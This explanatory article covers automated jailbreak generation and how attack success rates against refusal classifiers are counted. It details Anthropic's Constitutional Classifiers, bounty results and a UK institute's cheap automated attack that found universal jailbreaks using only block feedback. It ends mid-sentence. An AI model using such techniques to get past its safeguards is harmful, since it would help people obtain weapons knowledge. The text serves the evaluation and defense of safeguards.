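# Automated jailbreak generation and the attack rate on refusal classifiers

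## What refusal classifiers do and how attacks on them are counted

Large language models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series can provide enough information about chemistry, biology and computer security to help someone who wants to cause serious harm. Their developers add safeguards to block that help. One of the main safeguards is the *refusal classifier*, a separate automated system that checks requests, answers or both and blocks those it classifies as harmful. A *jailbreak* is a prompt, or a way of writing prompts, that gets the model to help despite the safeguards. Attackers, and the testers whom developers pay to imitate them, now use software to write and test large numbers of jailbreaks. Researchers usually report the percentage that succeed, called the attack success rate, which can be 2% or 64% for the same attack depending on how they count.

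### The layers around a model

The innermost layer is *refusal training*, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests. Developers also put classifiers around the model in case a prompt gets around this training. An input classifier scores the request before the model answers. An output classifier scores the answer while the model is writing it, because chat products show text as it appears and a developer cannot take back a sentence that the user has already read. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an output classifier that Anthropic built. At every token (a word or piece of a word), it re-estimates how likely the whole answer is to turn out harmful, and it cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a limit.

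An input classifier can miss a request that looks harmless until the answer arrives, and an output classifier can miss an answer that looks harmless without the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also at Anthropic, reduced both problems with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request. Running a large classifier on every conversation is expensive, so they later put a smaller one in front, which screens everything and passes on only suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations on sensitive topics and a slower reasoning model checks whether the answer breaks the rules. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the main model's activations (the numbers it computes on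 the way to each word) and pause the answer while a second check runs.

Besides using classifiers to screen texts, developers can act against users through account enforcement. OpenAI reviews accounts whose activity reaches set risk levels and may restrict, suspend or ban them. Its threat model includes people who combine individually permissible steps across sessions and accounts. A classifier that sees one exchange at a time is poorly suited to detecting them, so catching them requires *monitoring across requests*, which means looking for attack patterns over many requests or accounts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who also checks identities, so that banned users have trouble returning, and who retrains the model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks. The UK AI Security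 Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* groups safeguards into three types: system safeguards, which stop people who have access from getting harmful output; access safeguards, which keep dangerous people from gaining access; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two working as attacks change.

Sharma and colleagues measured what some of the layers contribute by running a random sample of prompts written by hired attackers against different set-ups. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them. Refusal training brought the figure to 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and input and output classifiers together to 0.5%. Sharma and colleagues say the 16% is probably so low because the attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers, so even a model without safeguards no longer gave the dangerous answer. The sample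 is therefore a better test of classifiers than of refusal training, since the attackers wrote the prompts for a system with classifiers in place.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls such layering by its common name, defense in depth. Layering helps only to the extent that the layers fail on different prompts. If two layers each miss one attack in ten, one in a hundred gets past both when their misses are independent, but one in ten does when they miss the same attacks. OpenAI therefore trains Astra's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers.

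### Scores, thresholds and blocked harmless requests

A classifier gives each text a score that serves as an estimate of how likely the text is to be harmful. The developer picks a threshold, and the system blocks whatever scores above it. Lowering the threshold lets fewer attacks through but blocks more harmless requests (*false positives*). When some harmless texts score higher than some harmful ones, as many do in biology, no threshold avoids both errors. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of scientists making a live vaccine, who have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against.

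Nearly all traffic is harmless, so even a low false positive rate affects many people. Developers therefore tend to set a maximum false positive rate, then choose the threshold that catches the most attacks within that limit. Sharma and colleagues tested combinations of input and output thresholds this way. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that a classifier refused 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats. Fixing the false positive rate allows a fair comparison between classifiers, because any classifier can look strong against attacks by refusing everything.

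The first prototype that Sharma and colleagues tested against attackers came close to that extreme, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The threshold accounts for only part of the difference, because the researchers had also widened the written list of harmless topics and the training data, and the later version covered only chemical weapons. Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better classifier can reduce both.

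Anthropic chose strict classifiers for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Its cybersecurity classifiers block some requests that are probably benign, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Users get more refusals as a result, but a minor jailbreak may get an attacker only into this margin, where the answers are of little use for an attack. In biology, Anthropic initially blocked almost all requests. When the biology classifier blocks a request, a less capable model answers instead. In August 2026, Anthropic reduced these fallbacks by about 85% after rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it.

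Published figures often don't show whether a safeguard has become better or merely stricter. The nonprofit SecureBio tested two of OpenAI's models with their safeguards on. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 33.8% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal and blocked 1% of the benign ones. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, failed to refuse 17.1% and blocked 4.7%. A stricter threshold on Sol's safeguards might have produced the same change, but checking this would require Sol's results at several thresholds.

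### Static and adaptive attacks

Between 2022 and 2024, jailbreaks went from being written by people to being generated by software. Users at first wrote them by hand and shared them online, although Perez and colleagues had one language model write test prompts for another in 2022. Zou and colleagues used optimization to generate attack text in 2023, and in 2024 Hughes and colleagues automated repeated tries against models whose inner workings the attacker cannot see.

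In a *static attack*, the attacker fixes the prompts in advance and needs no feedback from the target. For example, a tester can run a list of old jailbreaks against a new system and count how many succeed. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker revises the prompts based on the target's replies, and so has to see at least whether each attempt succeeded. More feedback makes it easier to find an attack that works. An ordinary user sees an answer or a refusal. OpenAI's outside testers also learned which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, and its own staff could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. An attack that insiders find in a day might therefore take an outsider much longer.

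Static tests are easy to run and repeat, but they make defenses look stronger than they are. Many evaluations reuse fixed sets of jailbreaks that worked on some earlier model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticizes this practice because testing against a fixed or low-budget attacker makes a defense look deceptively easy to build. In the experiments of *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), guards that kept a fixed attack's success rate near zero failed in roughly one episode in three once the attacker adapted.

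OpenAI's figures show how much test results depend on where the prompts come from. It collected prompts that attacker models had written to beat earlier GPT models, and ran them with the production classifiers switched off. On high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted in 5.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 97.3%. Sol's rate is low largely because of how the prompts were collected, as OpenAI notes, and doesn't indicate how Sol handles ordinary traffic. Half the prompts came from an attacker that wasn't used in Astra's training, which makes Astra's result stronger evidence than it would otherwise be. But no one had tuned the prompts against Astra, as a real attacker would. OpenAI separately tested attackers that adjust over several turns.

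### What an attack success rate counts

The *attack success rate* is usually the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeded, rather than the share of attacks that succeeded, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Studies also differ in how many tries they allow per request. In an invented example, a tester tries 50 jailbreaks once each on ten harmful requests, and ten of the 500 tries succeed, or 2%. Those successes fall on four of the ten requests, so the jailbreaks together succeed on 40% of requests. The best single jailbreak works on three requests, or 30%.

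| What the tester counts | Successes | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries | 10 | 500 | 2% |
| Requests answered at least once in 50 tries | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| Jailbreaks that work on most of the requests | 0 | 50 | 0% |

All three rates are correct. The 2% rate is for a single try. The 40% rate is for an attacker who keeps trying and needs only one success per request. It can be interpreted only alongside the *search budget*, the limit on an attacker's search for a jailbreak, which here is 50 queries per request. OpenAI's test with adaptive attackers applies the same idea to the defender. For a budget of n attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

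The bottom row concerns the *universal jailbreak*, one jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Developers fear it most because making a weapon takes many steps, and an attacker with a universal jailbreak doesn't have to search for a new one at each step. Studies define the term differently. Sharma and colleagues require detailed answers to the vast majority of queries in a domain. Clymer and colleagues require an automatic or trivially easy way to rewrite any question so that it gets the same answer as unrestricted access would. Cunningham and colleagues looked for attacks that got answers to all eight of their test questions, and counted any that got more than five as high-risk. The strength of a claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak therefore depends on the definition used.

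Comparing attack success rates can be misleading when the methods get different numbers of tries per request. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which a new attack method scored 89% and an established one 31%. The new method got 392 answers per request and needed only one success among them, while the established method got a single answer. If an attack succeeds on even 1% of tries for a given request, 392 independent tries will succeed at least once 98% of the time, so the two figures do not show which method is better.

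*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter measure that counts a request as broken only if all k tries succeed. With five independent tries, an attack that works 90% of the time passes this test only 59% of the time. This measure shows how reliable an attack is, which matters to an attacker who lacks the training to tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

### Fifty tries at 2%

If each try has a 2% chance of success and the tries are independent, so that the result of one carries no information about the next, the probability that 50 tries all fail is 0.98^50, or about 0.36. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore about 64%. For K tries that each succeed with probability p, the formula is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.02, this gives 87% for 100 tries and 98% for 200. On these assumptions, a defense that stops 98% of tries only delays an automated attack that can keep trying.

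Some requests are harder to jailbreak than others. In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, attacks succeeded on the hardest of ten questions in four attack reports and on the easiest in more than 30. If attacks succeed on 10% of tries for one request in five and never for the other four, the average is still 2% per try. But 50 tries per request would then break only about 20% of the requests, compared with 64% if every request had a 2% success rate. Any such variation around the same average lowers the share of requests broken, because further tries on a request that is already broken don't add to it.

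A comparison from Chouldechova and colleagues fits this pattern, because the model was much less likely to comply with some requests than with others. An earlier study found that a small model, Llama 2 7B Chat, complied with 31% of a set of supposedly harmful requests on a single plain try. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the same kind of model 50 tries per request, it complied at least once with 83%. If every request had a 31% chance on each try, that figure would have been practically 100%. The two runs used different settings and judges, so the single-try rate in the second may have been lower, but it would have had to fall to about 3.5% for equal odds across requests to explain the 83%.

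*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) gives the mathematics of the general case. On any one problem, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. The average over many problems can shrink far more slowly, following a power law, when enough of them have tiny odds of success. Llama 3 8B, one of the models in that work, lacked this tail of very resistant requests and did not follow the power law. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) builds on the same idea, representing the odds by a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, to estimate the risk at large numbers of tries. Researchers still disagree about how the success rate changes with more tries, so projections from a hundred tries to a hundred thousand rest on an unsettled curve. The model in *Escaping Alignment*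 (2026) implies no clean power law, and the paper attributes a reported speed-up at large numbers of tries to the limited size of the data sets.

Tries on the same request are also not independent. If a classifier always gives the same text the same score, repeating a blocked request 50 times gains nothing. If an attacker learns from the first 25 tries and doubles the chance of success per try to 4%, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries rises from 64% to 78%. A ban after ten tries limits that chance to 18%, unless a new account is easy to get. A judge (the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as a success) who sometimes passes harmless answers will inflate the measured rate, since every extra try is another chance for a mistake.

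### Four units of cost

A success rate should be reported with a measure of the attacker's effort. The easiest unit is the query, one message to the target. Logs record queries exactly, and Cunningham and colleagues report high-risk discoveries per thousand queries. The count omits work the attacker does elsewhere, such as practicing on a model on a private computer, and a message that took an expert an afternoon counts the same as one that a program produced in a second.

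Model fees, computing and wages can all be measured in money, and the research organization FAR.AI proposed a dollar formula in July 2026, but it is hard to decide which expenses to include. OpenAI estimates that one measured portion of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used the equivalent of 200,000 GPU-hours on the A100, an older Nvidia chip. That figure covers only running the model under test, not the models that wrote the attacks, and OpenAI calls it a partial accounting. The cost of a run also excludes the work of building the attack tool. That work may be the largest expense for the first jailbreak and add almost nothing to the cost of the hundredth, so the cost per jailbreak depends on how many jailbreaks the expense is spread over.

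Person-hours come closest to capturing what deters a human attacker, but they are hard to measure. Sharma and colleagues used usage logs, calibrated with participants' own reports, to estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours attacking their prototype (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). They warned that self-reporting may have inflated the estimate. Person-hours also don't account for the attacker's skill. They exclude machine time, so an automated attack can take few person-hours but many queries.

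Detections are the flags, warnings and bans that an attack sets off. Clymer and colleagues propose converting them into time. Their testers keep their accounts during the main trial, but each ban that the system would have imposed adds hours to their score. A separate team works out how many hours to add by trying to get past the identity checks. The conversion is necessary because the same ban may stop an attacker who has one verified account and barely slow one who has bought fifty. A count of detections also omits any practice away from the target, because the developer can't detect it.

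## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, 2025–2026

Constitutional Classifiers are refusal classifiers Anthropic developed to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic published the first system in January 2025 and a rebuilt one in January 2026. For each version in the rebuild, Anthropic reported how many serious jailbreaks its testers found and how many queries they sent. These counts allow an estimate of how much harder jailbreaks became to find, but it is very uncertain because the testers found so few.

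### Training on written rules

The classifiers are named after a constitution, a plain-language list of topics to allow and topics to block. In Anthropic's example, the constitution allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Sharma and colleagues turned this list into training data using a version of Claude that rarely refuses because it was trained only to be helpful. This model wrote requests on every topic, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers translated and paraphrased these examples and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers would learn to recognize a topic in many forms. They also added ordinary harmless requests from contractors.

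The list of allowed topics helped the classifiers catch attacks as well as avoid blocking harmless users. Adding synthetic examples from that list to the contractors' pool improved robustness by more than 40%. A classifier that distinguishes a chemistry lesson from a weapon recipe gives the lesson a low score, so the developer can lower the threshold without blocking more lessons.

Sharma and colleagues also had a language model write new attacks from descriptions of known jailbreak techniques. Some of these attacks were long and spread over several turns. Training on every attack that seemed to succeed made the classifiers worse. They learned to refuse harmless requests because many of the attacks had produced some harmful text without answering the original question. The researchers therefore kept only attacks whose answers overlapped enough with what an unrestricted model would have said.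 They balanced these attacks with a similar number of harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. The attacks and harmless questions together usually made up less than 2% of the training examples.

This material improved the prototype that human attackers tested, but Sharma and colleagues left it out of the later version used in their main automated test. They did so because its harmless questions were too close to the forbidden topics and made the training data less clear. That test therefore provides little evidence about the value of training on machine-written attacks.

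Training the output classifier posed a separate problem because it has to score every token, but each training example has only one label for the whole answer. An answer that becomes dangerous in its last paragraph may begin like a harmless one. Early in training, the researchers compared each token's score with the answer's label. They then gradually switched to comparing the highest score so far, because in use a single high score is enough to stop the answer. The same problem came up in the rebuild, where a different solution worked better.

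### The automated test

For the automated test, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training covered only chemical weapons. They then generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts aimed at ten forbidden questions, combining published techniques with some from their own testing. Some of the prompts used techniques absent from the training data. They discarded prompts that failed to get a harmful answer even from an unrestricted model, because these would have made any defense look good.

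Anthropic reports that the share of prompts that succeeded fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. No single way of transforming the ten questions worked on all of them. A language model judged each answer against a list of points typical of unrestricted answers, and could count an answer as harmful if it covered only a quarter of them. This low threshold made it easier for an attack to count as successful, which makes the 4.4% more impressive.

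Two features of the test favor the defender. First, the attack was static, and even so about 440 of the 10,000 prompts (4.4%) worked. Second, the researchers graded the classifiers mainly on complete answers, although users see the text as it is generated. When the researchers checked where the output classifier would have stopped each answer, they found that harmful information had already appeared in 1.17% of the attacks.

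The classifiers increased the compute needed to answer by 23.7%. Refusals on Claude.ai rose by 0.38 percentage points, but the rise was not statistically significant in the sample of 5,000 conversations, so the true figure could have been near zero or considerably higher. The increase was larger for chemistry. In 1,000 chemistry-related chats from a public collection, the model itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, but only 1.5% of those in an easier exam. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the small ones were not good enough at chemistry.

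### Human attackers and the public challenge

Sharma and colleagues had already invited 405 people to attack the prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. About 183 actively took part. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained a jailbreak that got even half of an unrestricted model's detail on all ten questions. One seemed to, but only because a fault in the surrounding software kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged it. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six questions across all their reports.

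Sharma and colleagues estimated how much partial answers would help an attacker by treating a weapons project as a chain of steps that must all succeed. They assumed that a step succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. If an attacker gets full detail on 60% of the steps and half detail on the rest, a 50-step project becomes roughly 100,000 times less likely to succeed than with an unrestricted AI model. The calculation doesn't allow for retries, though a real attacker could notice a failed step and ask again. The researchers call it illustrative, and it is more useful for explaining why they worry most about universal jailbreaks than for measuring risk.

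The prototype refused too much ordinary traffic to be usable. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public challenge to jailbreak a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Four participants answered all eight questions, none before the sixth day. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and the participant had to feed in parts of the answer to the last one. The other two participants answered all the questions without a universal method. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

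According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question. A success rate of four in 339 would leave out everyone who tried that question and failed, and so make the defense look weaker than it was. The four who succeeded each spent at least an estimated 33 hours, with an average of 50, and together account for only about 200 of the 3,700 hours. Their average is an estimate of how long a successful expert needs. A developer who wants to know how soon somebody will break a new system needs the 3,700-hour total, which includes everyone who failed, or simply the calendar time, which was six days.

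Even with a method that had worked on the other seven questions, the last one took at least three more hours of work. The sixth took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automated grader. The grader also scored the answers lower than an unrestricted model's on seven of the eight questions. On one question, the successful jailbreaks averaged 6.0, compared with 9.6 for an unrestricted model. Participants moved on as soon as they passed, which may explain some of that gap.

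The grader gave participants an advantage that criminals lack, because someone trying to make a weapon can find out whether an answer is right only by following it, which is slow and dangerous. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, whereas in production it could investigate accounts that set off many alarms and update the classifiers. But the classifiers Anthropic later deployed were smaller than those in the challenge and had to refuse fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to beat. The grader made few mistakes that mattered, since 0.26% of submissions would have had a different result if Anthropic had run it again.

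Anthropic first deployed the classifiers in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes this as a precaution, because the company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic introduced cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5 in 2026. The company did not expect to eliminate jailbreaks, but predicted that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on no more than 10 to 20 percent of days.

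### Judging the request and the answer together

Further testing of the first design uncovered two classes of weakness. Both arose because one classifier checked inputs, another checked outputs, and neither checked the whole exchange. Attacks that exploited these weaknesses also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, but only 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues were not much reassured by this drop, because the large difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find versions that reduced the model's capability even less.

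Cunningham and colleagues' remedy was the exchange classifier. It first scores the request alone, as an input classifier does. Then, while the model writes its answer, the classifier scores each batch of tokens together with the request. It stores its computations on the earlier text, so it doesn't have to reread the conversation for each batch. They did not need to train a new kind of classifier, because their existing input classifier worked well when given the answers too.

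Anthropic had human attackers try to jailbreak two systems, an exchange classifier on its own and a "last-generation" system, which was Anthropic's updated implementation of the first design. Both were set to refuse ordinary chats at the same rate. Attackers found about half as many serious jailbreaks per query against the exchange classifier, but it cost 50% more to run. The last-generation system used a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5 to read inputs and a smaller model to read answers, while the exchange classifier used a model the size of Haiku 3.5 to read both.

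### A cheaper first stage

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues added the smaller classifier, about a third the size of the large one, to screen all traffic first. Because it passes flagged exchanges to the large classifier instead of refusing them, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. In this arrangement, called a cascade, an attack that gets past the small classifier never reaches the large one, so the researchers set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their past attack examples.

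Because it is smaller, the small classifier uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the large one. It runs on all traffic, while the large one runs on only about 10%, so the small classifier accounts for about 77% of the system's compute. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Newer models and more efficient software explain much of this reduction, since the updated large classifier already used three times less compute without a cascade.

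As most of the remaining cost came from the small classifier, the next step was to replace it with something that costs almost nothing. A *linear probe* is a simple formula that uses the guarded model's own activations, which the model computes anyway in order to write its answer. At each token, the probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into an estimated probability of harm:

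p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the activations, *w* the weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with only 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

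Training a probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe's estimated probability of harm for that paragraph toward 50%. Cunningham and colleagues gave the most weight to the places where the probe's estimate was highest. The probe can then give low scores in a dangerous exchange until the danger appears, while a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange counts heavily as an error. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word would not cause a whole answer to be flagged. Each change helped, and the two together worked best. The combination also beat the first system's method, which relied on the highest score so far.

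The researchers compared probes and separate classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people tried to get information about weapons. The best probe let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed, nearly matching a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the two scores worked better than using either alone, because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. Pairing two separate classifiers helped less, since their scores were more alike.

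Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate what a model writes more easily than what it computes internally. The test on recorded exchanges can't confirm this, since none of the attackers was trying to get past a probe. The human attacks on the finished system are better evidence, although they tested the probe and classifier together.

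In the finished system, a probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then bases its decision on a roughly equal mix of the two scores. It uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first system on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

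### Fewer refusals

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran the finished system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic (a shadow deployment). It flagged 0.05% of queries, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%.

That comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. The 0.38% came from the small sample in which the increase was not statistically significant, and from classifiers that covered a different range of topics and guarded a different model. The drop is about 32% when measured against the previous-generation system in the 2026 tests, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. The two intermediate versions refused less than the final one, at 0.038% for the exchange classifier and 0.036% for the cascade. The move to probes greatly reduced computation but seems to have caused a few more refusals. Some of the flagged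 queries may have been harmful, in which case the false-positive rate is below 0.05%.

### Serious jailbreaks per thousand queries

Some versions were tested more than others, so Cunningham and colleagues compare them by discovery rate, the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand queries. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that worked on more than five of the eight questions. An attack worked on a question if the answer had at least half as much detail as an unrestricted model's. The table adds a 95% confidence interval for each rate, calculated from the published counts.

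| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001–0.032 | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 | 27.8 |
| Finished system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 | 3.5 |

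The intervals are wide because the counts are small. If every query has the same small chance of revealing a vulnerability, the number found in a round of testing follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events. A system that averages two discoveries per round could produce none in one round and five in another. The exact interval contains the true rates under which the observed count would not be surprisingly high or low.

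The exchange classifier's rate is less than half the last-generation system's, but their intervals overlap almost completely. Overlap doesn't prove that the rates are equal, so a direct comparison is more informative. The exchange classifier received about 25% of the queries in those two rounds. If both systems were equally easy to break, there would be about a 25% chance of it having two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities. The same calculation for the finished system gives about 15%. Neither result is strong evidence of an improvement.

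Pooling the three newer versions strengthens the evidence. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, a rate of 0.0081 per thousand. If they were as easy to break as the last generation, the chance of finding eight or fewer of the 21 vulnerabilities in them would be about 4.5%. Classifiers that see the whole exchange are therefore probably harder to beat, perhaps by a factor of about two. The data are not enough to tell which of the three is hardest to beat. Cunningham and colleagues describe the finished system as the most robust they tested, but that ranking depends on a single vulnerability. A second would have raised the system's rate to 0.010 per thousand, above the rates of the two intermediate versions.

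Even these calculations overstate what the counts can show, because they treat every query as an independent attempt. Attackers build on what they have learned, and a skilled person who finds one vulnerability is likely to find another. If a few such people joined or left between rounds, the rate could change even if the classifiers stayed the same.

Attack times support the same conclusion but come from even fewer cases. Four jailbreaks got the last-generation system to answer all eight questions at half detail, and they took a reported average of 27 hours to find. Only one did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. Cunningham and colleagues give an average of 33 hours for the cascade, but that covers all high-risk vulnerabilities, not only universal ones. The one high-risk vulnerability in the finished system took 30 hours to find, out of the 1,736 hours that the researchers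 estimate were spent on that version in total. This was the longest time to a first discovery for any version, but only three hours longer than the average for a universal jailbreak of the last-generation system.

### Changes between the rounds

The guarded model changed along with the classifiers. The last-generation system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the cascade protected Claude Opus 4, and the finished system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) reports that the company ran a bounty on Sonnet 3.7 until May 2025, then moved the participants to the newly released Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think that changing the model had little effect on the comparison between the first two systems, because earlier work had shown that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. That is plausible,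 but a more capable model may also follow a complicated jailbreak more accurately and give a more detailed answer.

Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions for the cascade and the finished system. This change alone could have raised or lowered the rate, since attacks on the first system had succeeded far more often on some questions than on others. The new participants received the old questions and their grading criteria for practice, which should have made their work easier.

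At the same time, the researchers raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and paid extra for more detailed answers, but paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. The larger reward for universal jailbreaks should have attracted more effort. But the lower payments for partial successes may have discouraged people from reporting attacks that worked on six or seven questions, which still count as high-risk. Such underreporting could partly explain a lower discovery rate.

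The effort behind each query can also vary. In the last round, participants sent about 114 queries an hour, so wider use of automated tools could change the count considerably. Cunningham and colleagues counted only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the free access for something else. This precaution was sensible, but it makes the count depend on the classifiers under test. A stricter classifier pushes more users over the 5% line and so lowers its own discovery rate.

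### Universal jailbreaks found outside the bounty

No bounty participant found a jailbreak of the cascade that produced answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unrestricted model's. In the abstract they submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Cunningham and colleagues present the cascade as their production system and cite this result as evidence that it protects against universal jailbreaks. In a footnote to the full paper, they add that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

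The footnote does not give the number of jailbreaks or the hours and queries they took, so they can't be added to the discovery rate. The jailbreaks do show that the rate applies to a particular group of attackers, people working mostly in their own time for a reward of up to $35,000. A well-funded group with better tools could have a much higher rate against the same classifiers.

Cunningham and colleagues make a stronger claim for the finished system than for the cascade. They report that nobody got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But this result also comes from the bounty, and they report no comparable attempt by outside experts with automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute tested an automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers in February 2026, a month after the paper appeared.

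## The UK AI Security Institute's automated test, February 2026

In February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that a fully automated attack had found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and for the input classifier that OpenAI uses with GPT-5, both of which protect public AI services. The attack adapts its requests using only whether the classifier blocked each previous one. The search cost a few hundred dollars, but it also set off many flags, which a developer could use to detect it.

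### The price and what it leaves out

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the research, reports that the attack took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330 against Anthropic's classifiers, and took about 800,000 queries and cost about $210 against OpenAI's. That is about 0.05 cents per query for Anthropic's and 0.03 cents for OpenAI's.

The institute tested the jailbreaks on questions about biological misuse that it had not used in the search, and graded each answer by checking for specific technical details. Against Anthropic's system, the average score rose from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% when the testers added basic prompting strategies. Against OpenAI's system, it reached 75.6%. When the institute took the best of 50 tries per question, the score against Anthropic's system with the added strategies rose to 80.4%, and the score against OpenAI's rose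 to 94.3%. These scores measure how complete the answers were, so they are not comparable with an attack success rate such as the 4.4% in Anthropic's own automated test.

Anthropic confirmed that the jailbreak would have met its bug bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak. Participants in that bounty found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the last-generation system with only slightly more queries than the automated search used. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different questions and grading, but it doesn't suggest that the automated search needed fewer queries per jailbreak, only that nobody had to write them.

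The $330 covers running the attack but not inventing it, which took months of research. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. If such work costs $10,000 a month, one month costs about 30 times as much as the run. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop less skilled attackers with smaller query budgets, and the institute's result doesn't show that those attackers could now get past them.

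The attack was also limited to the classifiers. The testers used a separate jailbreak, found by a person, to get past the model's own refusals. The institute considers jailbreaks of that kind much easier to develop. It withheld some details of the method and released no code or attack text. It informed both companies at least six weeks before publication, and both have reproduced the attack and developed countermeasures.

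The most important qualification for defenders is that the institute used accounts that were exempt from bans. On an ordinary account, repeated flags would probably have led to a ban, so the reported price is what the search costs when nobody acts on the flags.

### The cost in detections

An attacker who learns only whether each request was blocked has to be blocked many times. Each block reveals a little about the classifier, but it also leaves a record with the developer. A classifier that judges each exchange alone does not use that record, so the institute recommends monitoring across requests, which it calls batch-level monitoring. It expects that improving the classifiers alone would not be enough, because the attack is a general search method and does not depend on a single flaw that a developer can fix.

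Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, proposed a formula that counts flags as part of an attack's cost:

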